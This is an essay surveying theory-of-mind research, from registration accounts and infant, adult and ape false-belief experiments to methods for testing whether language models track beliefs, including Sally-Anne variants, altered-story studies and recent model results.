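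Full reasoning about beliefs is slow because so much can bear on an action. In an example from Butterfill and Apperly's *How to Construct a Minimal Theory of Mind* (2013), a woman reaches for the salt because she sees white grains, takes them for sugar and wants to sweeten her pie. Butterfill and Apperly asked what a fast system could track instead. They compare such a system to someone who knows nothing about toxins but avoids food that smells foul. This person tracks toxicity by smell and is right in many everyday cases.

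Their substitute for belief is registration, which they define in terms of encountering. A person encounters an object when it is in her field, which roughly means that it is close enough, well enough lit and not behind a barrier. She registers the object at a location if she most recently encountered it there. An infant could apply both definitions without having the concept of seeing or believing.

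Butterfill and Apperly then add four principles, which together allow an observer to predict actions:

1. Bodily movements form units directed at goals, such as getting a toy.
2. A person can act on an object only if she has encountered it. With this principle, a chimpanzee could work out that it is safe to go for food that a dominant rival never saw.
3. She will succeed only if the object is where she registers it. The chimpanzee could now also go for food that someone moved while the rival's view was blocked.
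4. She will act as if the object were where she registers it. An infant could now predict that a woman will reach into the wrong box.

The fourth principle is enough to give the right answer in the Sally-Anne story. Sally last encountered the marble in the basket, so she registers it there and will look there.

Registration is a relation to an object, however, and does not depend on how the person thinks of it. If Charly and Samantha are the same woman, anyone who stands to the left of Charly stands to the left of Samantha, and anyone who registers Charly in Baltimore registers Samantha there. Belief is different, because a man who doesn't know that they are the same woman can believe that Charly is in Baltimore without believing that Samantha is. In symbols, where *a* and *b* are names for the same thing:

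- Registers(person, *a*, place) implies Registers(person, *b*, place).
- Believes(person, "*a* is at the place") does not imply Believes(person, "*b* is at the place").

An observer who tracks only registrations could not understand why the man keeps searching for Samantha when he has just seen Charly in Baltimore. The observer should also struggle with beliefs about absence, such as the belief that the cupboard contains no red ball, because the person has no object to register.

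| Account | False belief about where something is | False belief about what something is |
|---|---|---|
| Early understanding | Infants look to the right place | Infants look to the right place |
| Two systems | Infants and adults look to the right place | Infants and adults look to the wrong place, but answer correctly from about age four |
| Behaviour rules | Infants look to the right place if a rule covers the case | No definite prediction |

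### Tests of the signature limit

In *Attributing False Beliefs About Object Identity Reveals a Signature Blind Spot*, Low and Watts (2013) showed 16 three-year-olds, 16 four-year-olds and 20 adults films about false beliefs, one kind concerning an object's location and the other its identity. In the location film, a puppet moved a ball from one box to the other while an actor had her back turned.

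The identity film began with four trials in which a man always reached for a blue object, never a red one. In the test, a toy dog-robot with one blue side and one red side travelled from the left box to the right box with its blue side facing the man. There it turned around in a recess that only the viewers could see, showing them that it had two colours. It then travelled back to the left box with its red side facing the man. He had seen a blue robot go into the right box and a red one come out, so he had reason to think a blue robot was still inside.

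A viewer who understood his mistake should expect him to reach into the right box, while one who tracked registrations should expect him to reach into the left box, because that is where he last encountered the only robot. Low and Watts recorded where viewers looked in the 1.75 seconds after a signal that he was about to reach, and then asked them which box he would look in. Other versions of the film swapped the colours and sides.

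| Age group | Correct first look, location | Correct first look, identity | Correct answer, location | Correct answer, identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-year-olds | 94% | 6% | 31% | 13% |
| Four-year-olds | 100% | 6% | 75% | 56% |
| Adults | 90% | 25% | 100% | 95% |

This is the pattern that two-systems theory predicts, but the design allows a simpler explanation. In the identity film, a viewer who ignored the man's beliefs and just looked at the robot would also look at the wrong box. The case for registration therefore depends on the good results in the location film. In both familiarisation trials for that film, the actor had reached to the side where she later wrongly believed the ball to be, so a viewer who simply expected her to reach that way again would pass. A true-belief control, in which she watched the ball move to the other side, would have revealed whether viewers were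 doing this, but Low and Watts did not include one.

Other experiments suggest that infants do not have the identity limit. In *Which Penguin Is This?*, Scott and Baillargeon (2009) tested 18-month-olds with two toy penguins. One came apart into two pieces, but looked the same as the other when assembled. During familiarisation, a woman always found the two-piece penguin apart, hid a key in it and put it together. Then, while she was away, an experimenter assembled the two-piece penguin and put it under a transparent cover, and put the one-piece penguin under an opaque cover. When the woman came back with her key, infants looked longer if she reached for the transparent cover than if she reached for the opaque one. They seemed to expect her to mistake the visible penguin for the one-piece penguin and search for the two-piece penguin under the opaque cover. The pattern reversed if she had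 watched the experimenter.

Butterfill and Apperly replied that the infants could have managed by considering types of object. The woman expects one penguin of each type and can see what looks like the one-piece type, so the other type must be under the opaque cover. Scott, Richman and Baillargeon (2015), in *Infants understand deceptive intentions to implant false beliefs about identity*, found this reply puzzling. If registration relates a person to a particular object and its properties, it is hard to see how the woman could register a type that the object only appears to be. The objection is fair because a theory that lets registration include mistaken appearances loses part of the limit that made it testable.

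Scott and colleagues designed a test that this reply could not explain. Seventeen-month-olds watched an owner who kept toys that rattled and threw silent ones into a bin. Whenever she left, a second woman, the thief, played with the rattling toys but ignored the silent ones. In the test, the owner left a rattling toy behind. The thief hid it in her pocket and replaced it with a silent toy from the bin that either looked identical or was a different colour. An infant who understood that the thief wanted the owner to mistake one toy for the other should find the different colour surprising. An infant who tracked only registrations should expect neither replacement to fool the owner, because she would register the silent toy as the silent toy it was.

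The experiment included 36 infants. Those who saw the different-coloured replacement looked for 19.6 seconds, and those who saw the identical one looked for 11.3 seconds. In a control condition, the toy that the owner left behind was silent, so the thief had no clear reason to steal it. The infants then looked about equally long at both replacements, which rules out a simple reaction to the change of colour. In further experiments, infants treated the trick as workable only if the owner did not routinely shake her toy on returning, and they expected a workable trick to fool her. These results are hard to reconcile with the identity limit. However, the first experiment compared groups of nine infants on a single looking-time trial, much like the 2005 study that another laboratory later failed to replicate.

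*Mindreading in adults* (Carruthers, 2017) accepts that adults sometimes track mental states quickly and sometimes slowly, but denies that this requires two sets of concepts. It proposes that one system works automatically where it can and often needs help from slower procedures, such as mentally rotating an image to work out what someone else sees. On this account, the slower system contains the faster one and uses the same concepts. Adults might then look at the wrong box in the robot film because 1.75 seconds is too short to work out which colour the man saw each time.

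Low and Watts had already answered a different one-system explanation, that the identity film demands more self-control. Adults have mature self-control and still looked at the wrong box. One-system theorists also consider speaking more demanding than looking, yet half of the four-year-olds and 70% of the adults answered correctly after looking the wrong way. This reply does not rule out Carruthers's explanation, because viewers had more time before they answered. In *Cognitive Architecture of Belief Reasoning in Children and Adults*, Low, Apperly and colleagues defend two systems by arguing that each uses a different model of the mind, which should produce its own pattern of errors in children and adults.

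Butterfill and Apperly proposed an experiment that could help decide between these explanations. Two identical balls start behind a screen. One comes out and goes back, and then the other comes out and leaves. An onlooker who never sees both at once will think there was only one ball and that it has gone. The balls look the same from every side, so viewers do not have to rotate anything mentally. If adults' quick looks were still wrong, mental rotation could not be the reason.

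### A ladder of claims about a language model

A tester can use these distinctions without settling what infants understand. The distinctions suggest four claims about a language model, each stronger than the one before. The table lists them from weakest to strongest and, for each claim after the first, gives a result that the previous claim would not explain.

| Claim | What the model does | Result that separates it from the previous claim |
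|---|---|---|
| Surface rule | Links features of the text to a reply | |
| Record of what someone saw | Keeps track of which events each person witnessed | Its answer changes when only the person's access to an event changes |
| Limited tracking | Uses the record to predict where the person will look for something | It predicts a search in the wrong place, as well as reporting that the person missed the move |
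| General causal model | Works out how beliefs, wishes and new evidence combine to produce actions | It also predicts correctly when the person does not recognise what she has seen |

In the earlier example, a colleague moved a user's budget from Drafts to Final. To distinguish a model that follows a surface rule from one that keeps a record of what she saw, the tester can keep the log entry about the move the same and vary whether she was in a meeting or watching the folder on her screen. A rule based only on the log entry would give the same answer in both cases. The tester should describe her absence in several ways, because a more elaborate rule could respond to the word "meeting".

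To rule out behaviour rules in people, Butterfill and Apperly also suggest asking them why someone else searched in the wrong place. A child who mentions what the person thought is doing more than predicting behaviour. This is less useful with a language model, which was probably trained on many such explanations and could repeat one because it fits the story.

A model that keeps a record might correctly report that the user missed the move and still predict that she will open Final. Hu and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Zhou and colleagues in which GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 could track beliefs in social scenarios but struggled to use those beliefs to choose actions. Current models are much stronger, but a test should still check whether they use what they can report. Powell and colleagues suspected a similar gap in infants.

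To separate limited tracking from a general causal model, the test could have the colleague rename the budget "Q3 plan" when moving it. The user then sees "Q3 plan" in Final on her phone, but doesn't open it or realise that it is the budget. She last encountered the budget in Final, so a model that tracked only registrations would predict that she will look there. A model that represented her belief would predict that she will look in Drafts.

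One correct answer of this kind would not establish a general causal model. *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a theory of mind from a model of one situation. A program that predicts how a student chooses between food trucks is a model of that student's choice, just as a circuit diagram describes one circuit rather than electromagnetism in general. A person with a theory of mind can build new models for any number of people, including models of what one person thinks another knows. Chandra and colleagues propose writing such a theory as a small programming language with built-in terms such as "knows", "wants" and "thinks". They also describe a reduced version for a three-year-old who cannot represent false beliefs.

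A test of the strongest claim should therefore change the structure of the situation as well as its names and objects. The tester could add a second colleague who is wrong about what the user believes, give the user a clue from which she could infer the move, or change which file she wants while keeping her belief about the budget the same. The tester should also separate knowledge of the world from the theory of mind, as Chandra and colleagues do. A model could fail the "Q3 plan" test only because it doesn't know that a renamed file keeps its contents, so the tester should check separately whether it knows this.

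None of the four claims requires the language model to work as people do. It could have a general causal model of belief and action that differs from the human one, so a claim that its computation matches people's needs further evidence.

### Why a model's limits may differ from ours

Passing the "Q3 plan" test may not show that a language model has gone beyond limited tracking. The identity limit is a prediction about a system that has to be fast and use little memory and attention. A language model works under different constraints and learns mainly from what people write. Adults watching the robot film showed the limit in their first looks but almost never in their spoken answers, so text may contain little trace of it.

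A model could even pass the "Q3 plan" test by failing to realise that the two names refer to the same file. Someone who watches the two-coloured robot sees one object and has to work out that another person might think there are two. A language model reads two names, "the budget" and "Q3 plan", and has to work out that they refer to one file. If it failed to connect them, it would correctly predict that the user will go to Drafts, but without tracking what she believes. A true-belief control would detect this. If someone has told her that "Q3 plan" is the budget, she should go to Final, but a model that treated the names as two files would still predict Drafts. Butterfill and Apperly planned a similar control for infants, in which the onlooker plainly knows that one puppet has two different faces.

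A signature limit for a language model has to come from a hypothesis about how that model works. For example, a model that stored only one believed location for each object should do well with one user but mix up two users who had seen different moves. A model that could represent only what people believe about objects should fail questions about what one person thinks another believes. The evidence on such nested beliefs is mixed. Hu and colleagues cite a 2023 study by He and colleagues in which models did worse with each added level of nesting, and a 2024 study by Street and colleagues in which GPT-4 did better than people at the sixth level.

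Apperly and Butterfill count an error as a signature limit only if neither a lack of general processing resources nor the individual's learning history can explain it. A matched task without mental states can help rule out the first explanation. If a model also loses track of which version of a file is stored on each of several computers, its confusion about what several users believe may come from a general processing limit. Learning history is harder to rule out, because a model may have read far more stories about people who don't see something being moved than about people who fail to recognise a renamed file.

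## Building controls that separate tracking from heuristics

A control rules out a heuristic only if the heuristic and tracking would produce different answers. Testers should therefore list the competing heuristics before writing any stories, and work out the answer each would produce in every condition. Infant researchers often identified competing heuristics only after a result was published, and their disputes are now a useful source of heuristics to check for.

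### Four stories and four rules

In this version of the Sally-Anne story, the marble starts in a box and Anne moves it to a basket. The question is where Sally will look for it.

- **A:** Sally is out of the room during the move.
- **B:** Sally watches the move.
- **C:** Sally is out of the room during the move, but Anne then tells her that the marble is in the basket.
- **D:** Sally watches the move and leaves. Anne then puts the marble back in the box.

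| Method | A | B | C | D | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Track Sally's belief | Box | Basket | Basket | Basket | 4 |
| Name the original location | Box | Box | Box | Box | 1 |
| Name the current location | Basket | Basket | Basket | Box | 2 |
| Name the original location if she left, otherwise the current one | Box | Basket | Box | Box | 2 |
| Name the place where she last saw it | Box | Basket | Box | Basket | 3 |

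Three of the four rules give the correct answer on A, so retelling A with new names and objects could not separate these rules from tracking. Adding B, the true-belief control, eliminates only the rule of naming the original location. A model that passes both A and B could still be relying on whether Sally left, which D would reveal, or on where she last saw the marble, which C would reveal.

The total score can mislead because a model could score 75% by always following the last-saw rule or by always answering "basket". Swapping the two containers in half of the stories would reveal a preference for the word "basket", but not a habit of naming whichever place the marble moved to first. The tester should therefore report the answers for each condition separately.

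A model could also get all four stories right, including condition C, by naming the place where Sally last saw the marble unless a message mentions another place. To rule out this heuristic, the tester can add a condition E, in which Anne writes Sally a note saying that the marble is in the basket, but the note slips behind a cupboard and Sally never reads it. Sally should look in the box, but the heuristic gives the basket. Condition C should then use a note as well, so that the two stories differ only in whether the note reaches her. For an office assistant, the equivalent of E is a bounced email about a moved file.

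A model using the perceptual-access heuristic would also pass all five conditions if being told counts as access. Adding a third location, as in the three-box test by Fabricius and colleagues, can separate this heuristic from tracking. Suppose Sally watches the marble go from the box to the basket and leaves, and Anne then moves it to a drawer. A model that tracks Sally's belief should answer the basket, which is neither the marble's original location nor its current one. If the model predicts only that Sally will be wrong, nothing in that prediction favors the basket over the box.

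### Why children fail the true-belief control

The same heuristic is one explanation of why many children who pass the false-belief task fail the true-belief control. The pragmatic explanation is that the question is so easy that they suspect a trick. The two explanations make different predictions when Sally watches the move and never leaves. She has full access throughout, so children who reason about access should answer correctly. Children who suspect a trick should still go wrong, because the question is just as easy as when she leaves and comes back. Giving children a good reason for the question should help only if the pragmatic explanation is right. Rakoczy and Oktay-Gür found that an announcement about easy questions could remove the errors, which supports the pragmatic explanation.

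Other evidence suggests that some younger children do reason about access. In *Discrimination of False Response from Object Reality in False Belief Test*, Süngü and Alıcı (2025) gave 150 Turkish preschoolers a standard task and three new ones. In the new tasks, a doll puts a ball in a basket and asks the experimenter to move it to a box while the doll is away. The experimenter moves the ball to the box, leaves it in the basket, or takes it away. The last column below adds a rule that Süngü and Alıcı did not consider.

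| While the doll is away | Belief | Perceptual access | Real location | Where she last saw it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ball moves to the box without her asking | Basket | Basket | Box | Basket |
| It moves to the box, as she asked | Box | Basket | Box | Basket |
| It stays in the basket, against her request | Box | Box | Basket | Basket |
| It disappears, against her request | Box | Box or basket | Gone | Basket |

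In the standard task, 68% of the children named the ball's real location. When the experimenter had done as the doll asked, 16% said the doll would look in the basket, which Süngü and Alıcı count as a sign of access reasoning. When the ball had disappeared, 14% said the basket. The researchers doubled this figure because a child who expects only that the doll will be wrong should choose the box just as often. Averaging 16% and 28%, they estimated that children reasoned about access 22% of the time, from reality 53% of the time, and about belief the remaining 25%.

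A child who thinks that people look where they last saw things would also say "basket" in both of the conditions behind the 22% estimate, so that estimate can't distinguish the two rules. The four tasks together can, because each column of the table is a different set of answers. Every child did all four, so scoring each child's whole set would have used the design better than averaging across the group.

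A language model could fail a true-belief control for a pragmatic reason too. Its training data probably includes many stories in which someone moves an object while a character is away, most of them written as puzzles about false belief, so it may treat the new story as another false-belief puzzle. Hu and colleagues say the relation between theory of mind and pragmatic communication needs more research. Testers can do what the psychologists did and tell the model that some questions are simple checks, or give someone in the story a practical reason to ask the question. If the errors then disappear, they were not good evidence that the model follows an access rule.

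### When the control changes what the subject sees

All the rules so far, like Perner and Ruffman's behaviour rules, are about people. Buttelmann (2014) points out that such explanations apply mainly to tasks where an object changes location, which is a reason to test other kinds of false belief too.

*False belief in infancy* (Heyes, 2014) argues that the infant results might not involve any rules about people. On this low-level novelty account, infants look longer at colours, shapes and movements that differ from what they remember of the experiment so far. Showing that a person has missed an event usually changes what the infant sees or remembers, and that change alone could produce the result.

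In Onishi and Baillargeon's experiment, the infants first saw an arm move towards the green box three times and never towards the yellow one. A reach into the yellow box was therefore new, and the infants did look longer at it in the two conditions where the woman should have expected the toy to be in the green box. In the other two conditions, they had recently seen the toy move towards the yellow box, so movement in that direction was no longer new.

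The account needs a further assumption, because infants in one of the first two conditions had also seen the toy move to yellow. Heyes suggests that the woman's reappearance immediately afterwards disrupted their memory of the move. This assumption is reasonable because there is independent evidence for this kind of interference in infants, adults, monkeys and pigeons, but nobody had measured whether it happened in this experiment.

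Heyes explains the results of Southgate and colleagues in a similar way. The ringing and the actor's turning head may have distracted the children from the ball, so they looked where they themselves last remembered it. This explanation fits both of the original false-belief trials, but it also predicts that children will pass the unseen-move trial, which most children in the later replications failed. Those failures count against both this explanation and belief tracking.

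Screens can cause the same problem. Surian, Caldi and Sperber used tall screens to keep a cartoon caterpillar from seeing some cheese and an apple, but the screens also hid much of the food from the infants. According to Poulin-Dubois, Rakoczy and colleagues in *Do infants understand false beliefs*, the conditions of the helping experiment differed in how interested the man seemed in the toy. He showed interest throughout the false-belief condition but watched the toy's transfer in a detached way in the true-belief condition, so infants might have brought him the toy only when he seemed to want it.

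Heyes recommends an inanimate control, which keeps the shapes and movements of the original but removes any cues that the agent is alive. The verbal equivalent is a false-photograph task, in which a photograph, rather than a belief, is out of date. Poulin-Dubois and colleagues describe an experiment much like the 2005 one in which a toy crane replaced the woman. The infants' looking times followed the original pattern, although adults who watched did not attribute beliefs to the crane. The infants may have been responding to something simpler than belief, or they may attribute beliefs to far more things than adults do. An inanimate control is therefore more informative when the effect disappears than when it remains.

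A sentence about Sally leaving changes the model's input as well as what Sally knows, and either change could affect the model's answer. The tester can check which one matters by having someone else leave at the same point. If Tom leaves and Sally watches the object being moved from the box to the basket, she should look in the basket. A model that names the original location after any departure will answer that she looks in the box.

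### The attention-check artefact

Features of the procedure unrelated to the story can also produce an effect. Kovács, Téglás and Endress reported in 2010 that adults track another's belief even when it is irrelevant to their task. Participants watched films in which a ball rolled around a table and behind a screen. When the screen fell, they had to press a key as soon as they saw the ball. An animated character left partway through each film, so its belief about the ball could differ from the participant's. Participants who did not expect a ball detected it faster if the character had reason to expect one.

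In *A Second Look at Automatic Theory of Mind*, Phillips, Ong and colleagues (2015) replicated this result three times, but they also found a pattern that belief tracking does not explain. Participants were slow whenever they and the character shared a belief, even if both correctly expected the ball. The researchers traced this to an attention check in which participants pressed another key when the character left. The character left later in the films where the two beliefs matched, so participants had less time between the two key presses, which tends to slow the second one.

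Phillips and colleagues then separated the character's belief from the timing of the check. The table shows the size of the pattern in each version.

| Version | Could the character form different beliefs? | Did the timing of the check differ with belief condition? | Size of the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three repetitions of the original | Yes | Yes | 175, 121 and 66 ms |
| A wall blocks the character's view throughout | No | Yes | 109 ms |
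| A lightbulb replaces the character, and participants respond when it comes on | No | Yes | 86 ms |
| Participants respond when the character returns, at the same time in every film | Yes | No | 12 ms (not significant) |
| The character is present, but the lightbulb comes on at times unrelated to belief | Yes | No | 5 and −33 ms (not significant) |

The effect followed the timing, not the belief. Phillips and colleagues concluded that this removed the main evidence for automatic belief tracking in adults, but did not show that adults don't do it. Nor did it undermine the related results with infants, because the infants did not have to press keys.

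El Kaddouri, Bardi and colleagues, in *Measuring spontaneous mentalizing with a ball detection task*, objected that moving the check to the character's return removes participants' reason to watch the character at the crucial moment. They kept the check at the character's departure and timed events identically in all the films. The 57 students, when they did not expect a ball, still detected it 12 milliseconds faster if the character should have expected one (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 22.8).

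The attention check can't explain this small difference, but the ball's path might. In the films where the character should expect a ball, the ball rolls behind the screen, the character leaves, and the ball rolls away. In the others, the ball rolls out of the scene, returns after the character has left and rolls out again. A participant who ignored the character would still have seen two different films. Repeating the experiment with a wall in front of the character would show whether the difference depends on what the character could see, but El Kaddouri and colleagues did not do this.

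False-belief stories for language models can have similar flaws, such as being longer than the true-belief stories or mentioning one container more often. A tester can vary each feature independently of the character's belief, as Phillips and colleagues did with the lightbulb, and check whether the model's answers change with the feature or with the belief.

### Giving tracking a definite prediction

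A logically sound control can still be inconclusive. In *Why can some implicit Theory of Mind tasks be replicated*, Kulke, Johannsen and Rakoczy (2019) tested whether viewers of the two-window films just look at the ball's last location. They added a true-belief version of the seen-move trial in which the actress also watches the bear take the ball away. Viewers who look at the ball's last location should look to that side in both trials. Viewers who track her belief should look there only in the original trial, since in the new one she has no reason to open either window.

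The researchers preregistered three studies and analysed data from 75 people in each. They measured preference on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means a person looked equally at both sides.

- **Adults, filmed actress:** viewers preferred the ball's last location in the new control (0.30), as the object rule predicts, but the actress's believed location in the unseen-move trial (0.38), as belief tracking predicts. They had no significant preference in the seen-move trial, where both explanations predict the same side.
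- **Children of four and a half to five and a half, same films:** the only significant preference was for the ball's last location in the new control (0.37).
- **Adults, animated films:** viewers had no significant preference in any condition.

Neither explanation fits all of this. Kulke and colleagues suspected that the filmed actress had given the adults a cue, because at the end she turned back towards the side where she believed the ball was. In the animated version, the character returned through a central door. They also doubted that anticipatory looking is a measure of belief tracking at all, since many viewers did not look ahead in the simple familiarisation trials. In the first study, 40 of the 75 adults made no first look towards either side in the test.

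Another weakness of the new control is that belief tracking predicts no preference. A bored or confused viewer will also show no preference, so a null result can't count as a success for tracking. Testers of language models should avoid equivalent questions, such as whether Sally will look in the box or the basket after she has seen Anne take the marble home. Tracking predicts one definite answer in each of conditions A to E, and a model that guesses has a 1 in 32 chance of getting all five right.

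### Blindfold tests

In most controls, the subject can tell from the scene whether a person has seen an event, for example by whether she is in the room or facing the object. The subject has watched people in such situations before and may have learned how they behave. In 1998, Heyes proposed a test for apes that avoids this problem. The subject tries on two pairs of goggles, or similar devices, that look alike apart from an arbitrary mark such as colour. Only one pair lets the wearer see. The subject doesn't watch anyone else wear them before the test. If it then predicts a wearer's behaviour correctly, it must have used its own experience to work out what the wearer could see.

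Senju and colleagues used the idea with 18-month-olds in 2011. For five minutes, an experimenter put a black cloth between each infant's eyes and various toys. Half of the infants had an opaque cloth, and half had one that looked the same but was see-through. All the infants then watched the same film, in which a puppet put a toy in the left-hand box, an actress put on a similar-looking blindfold, and the puppet took the toy away. After she removed the blindfold, 14 of the 18 infants who knew the opaque cloth looked first towards the left-hand box, compared with 6 of the 18 who knew the see-through cloth.

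Both groups saw the same film, so nothing in it can explain the difference. Heyes called the experiment very promising, but suggested other explanations. Infants who knew the opaque cloth may have found the blindfold more distracting and missed the toy's removal. They would then have looked where they themselves thought the toy was. The experimenter also often held the cloth some distance from the infant's face, so infants could have noticed that it resembled sheer or thick fabrics at home and drawn on what they had seen people do around those.

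Kano, Krupenye and colleagues addressed these points in *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent’s action*, a 2019 study of 47 chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans. Each ape watched a keeper-like demonstration in which an experimenter moved food and objects behind a cloth barrier.

The barrier was opaque for 23 of the apes and see-through at close range for the other 24, although the two kinds looked the same from a distance. All the apes then watched a film in which a man saw an object go into one of two boxes and then hid behind such a barrier. While he was there, a character in an ape costume moved the object to the other box and then took it away. The box where the man falsely believed the object to be was therefore different from the box it had last been in, whereas in the infant version they were the same box.

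In a comparison of 30 apes, the two groups differed in how long they looked at the boxes (p = 0.033) but not in where they looked first. Apes familiar with the opaque barrier looked longer at the box where the man had last seen the object, and the others had no clear preference. Kano and colleagues used cloth that the apes did not normally see, had the same experimenter perform the same actions for both groups at each site, and found that the groups had watched the object's movements equally closely. These precautions answer Heyes's objections well. The result is less convincing, because only one of the two measures showed a difference.

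A separate control makes simple distraction a less likely explanation for apes' behavior. In *A test of the submentalizing hypothesis*, Krupenye, Kano and colleagues (2017) ran an inanimate version of an earlier false-belief test. Kano and colleagues report that a follow-up control to that earlier test ruled out the possibility that the apes were merely responding to general cues.

### The logical problem

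Povinelli and Vonk raised a more general difficulty in a 2004 article on chimpanzees. Because nobody can observe a mental state directly, a subject working out that Sally has missed the move must start from something observable, such as her absence, and predict something observable, such as where she will search. A rule that links her absence directly to her search makes the same prediction without representing what she believes. Philosophers call this the logical problem. Adding conditions doesn't solve it, because a critic can always propose another rule for each new condition. A few rules about absences, conversations and lost notes would cover conditions A to E.

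The blindfold test is the best-known reply. The subject has never seen how anyone behaves in the blindfold, so it has had no chance to learn a rule about it. A critic can still say the infant learned only that the cloth blocks things, as a wall does, and then applied an old rule about people behind walls. Even if the infant worked out that the actress could not see, it might have used a rule to predict her search, without attributing a belief to her. Senju and colleagues accepted this second limit. The test is therefore better evidence that infants understand seeing than that they understand belief.

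A stronger reply is to examine how a subject's predictions are related. Suppose there are four signs that a person has missed an event (she is absent, has her back turned, wears a blindfold or never gets the message) and three things to predict (where she will look, what she will tell a friend and whether she will be surprised). A subject using separate rules would need a link from each sign to each prediction, or 12 links. A subject that keeps a record of what the person knows would need only seven, four from the signs to the record and three from the record to the predictions.

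Separate rules and a shared record also differ in what happens when the subject learns a fifth sign. If it learns the sign only in connection with where people look, separate rules give it no basis for using the sign to predict what a person will say or whether she will be surprised. With a shared record, the new sign should change all three predictions at once. A record that draws on every sign and guides every prediction does what mental-state tracking requires, even if it could also be called a complicated rule.

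A language model has never worn a blindfold, but a tester can tell it what a new sign means. The instructions might state that a grey tag on a folder hides any changes from people outside the finance team, while a blue tag leaves them visible. In half of the tests, these meanings would be swapped. The story about a colleague and a grey-tagged folder could then stay the same word for word while the correct prediction changed, just as the infants all watched the same film. The model is unlikely to have learned from its training text how people behave around grey-tagged folders. The tester should ask where the colleague will look, what she will tell others and whether the folder's contents will surprise her. A model that gets only the first question right may have only a rule about where people search.

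## Using new and altered stories

A language model has probably seen the Sally-Anne story in training, unlike a story about grey-tagged folders. It may have memorized the exact wording, or it may have learned the plot, in which the right answer is where the object was first put. Changing the names and objects prevents the model from relying on memorized wording, but it could still answer correctly by remembering the plot.

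In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) wrote new items with the same logic as published ones but different content. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Meta's LLaMA2-70B scored at or near the maximum on both sets of false-belief stories. The models' success therefore didn't depend on the published wording, though they could still have relied on the familiar plot.

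New items can also be easier or harder than the old ones. In a test of understanding hints, both LLaMA2-70B and people did better on the new items, so those items were probably easier. If they had been harder, a tester without human scores might have wrongly concluded from the model's lower score that it had memorised the old items.

A tester can go further and replace the familiar words. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had models play rock-paper-scissors with the letters J, Q and Z in place of the usual words, because models show biases in the conventional game. The rules and payoffs stayed the same. A Sally-Anne story with invented words for the containers would also keep its plot, so the tester has to change the events too.

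### The dispute of 2023

*Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (Kosinski, 2023) used 40 new tasks. Half were transfer stories like Sally-Anne, and half were contents stories, in which a container has a misleading label. A research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote the tasks in August 2021, and the models' training data came from before September 2021, so the models are unlikely to have read them. In the first version of the study, a GPT-3.5 model called davinci-003 solved 90% of the tasks.

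*Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) changes two of these stories in four ways each. In one story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". In the other, Mark moves a cat from a basket to a box while John is out. The last column shows the probability GPT-3.5 gave the wrong word when asked what the character believes.

| Alteration | Right answer | Probability of the wrong answer |
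|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | Popcorn | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | No reason to say chocolate | 98% |
| A friend has told Sam about the popcorn, and she believes the friend | Popcorn | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label | Popcorn | 87% |
| Both of the cat's containers are transparent | Box | 94% |
| The cat sits on the containers, not in them, and John looks around | Box | 97% |
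| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat, and John believes him | Box | 97% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | Box | 99% |

In one version of the story, Sam is delighted to find the transparent bag. When Ullman asked what Sam loves eating, GPT-3.5's most likely answer was popcorn, but an extra space before one sentence of the story changed it to chocolate. Ullman argued that failures on such small changes should outweigh a high average score, because a model can answer most questions correctly without a general method, as someone can by memorising a multiplication table.

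Kosinski then revised the tasks and added three true-belief controls to each, along with versions of all four stories that swapped the contents or locations. For each of the eight stories, a model had to answer one question about the facts and one about the character's belief, and it failed the task if it made a single error. Davinci-003's score fell to 60% after the rewording and to 20% with the controls. GPT-4's score fell from 95% to 75%; it solved 90% of the contents tasks and 60% of the transfer tasks.

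Kosinski compares the 75% score with that of six-year-olds, but the children's score comes from ordinary false-belief tasks. Many children of that age fail true-belief controls, so they would probably have scored lower under Kosinski's scoring rule.

Kosinski also objected that eight failures on two tasks don't show how often a model fails, and that a model might fail the transparent-bag story because it doesn't understand transparency. But in Kosinski's own controls, the character opened the bag and looked inside, so the model didn't have to infer from the bag's transparency that the character could see the contents.

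Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2024), in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, answered the first objection by writing as many as four altered versions of each of Kosinski's 40 original stories. GPT-4 got 97.5% of the original transfer stories right and 83.3% of the versions in which someone told the character about the move. It got 68.8% right when the question was about the person who had moved the object, and none right when the containers were transparent or the object was on top of them.

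An older model, davinci-002, scored 93.8% on the other-person version, 71.4% on the on-top version and 66.7% on the transparent version. The right answer in all three is the object's real location, so a model that often just names that location would do well even if it were no better at tracking beliefs.

### Searching for stories a model gets wrong

People who write alterations by hand may miss the ones that matter. ExploreToM, which Melanie Sclar and colleagues published in 2024, searches for hard stories automatically. It builds them from simple actions, such as entering a room, moving an object or telling someone where it is. After every action, the program updates a record of what each character knows, so it can work out the right answers. It also tests the target model on unfinished stories and is more likely to extend the ones the model gets wrong.

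GPT-4o's accuracy on these stories was as low as 9%. This shows that GPT-4o can fail on stories that combine simple actions, but not how often it fails on ordinary stories, because the program searched for hard ones. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of getting any story right and its errors are random. If a search kept only the stories the model got wrong, the model's score on them would be 0%, but it would get about 80% of them right on a second attempt. Testers should therefore run the selected stories again and also report the score on a random sample from the same generator.

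Sclar and colleagues found that some of the failures occurred because models did not reliably track the facts in a story, so those failures provide little evidence about belief tracking.

### How models of 2025 and 2026 do

In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) tested newer models with the kinds of alteration Ullman used. They wrote new stories because the models might have seen Ullman's in training. Claude was the only model whose written reasoning they could switch off completely. A model earned full marks if its answer and reasoning were both correct, and half marks if its answer came close or it corrected itself when asked why. Each figure below averages two questions about one story.

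| Alteration | Claude, no written reasoning | Claude | GPT-5 | DeepSeek R1 | Grok-3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparent box with a misleading label | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Character cannot read | 75% | 100% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| Friend has revealed the contents | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% | 100% |
| Character filled and labelled the box | 50% | 100% | 75% | 100% | 75% |
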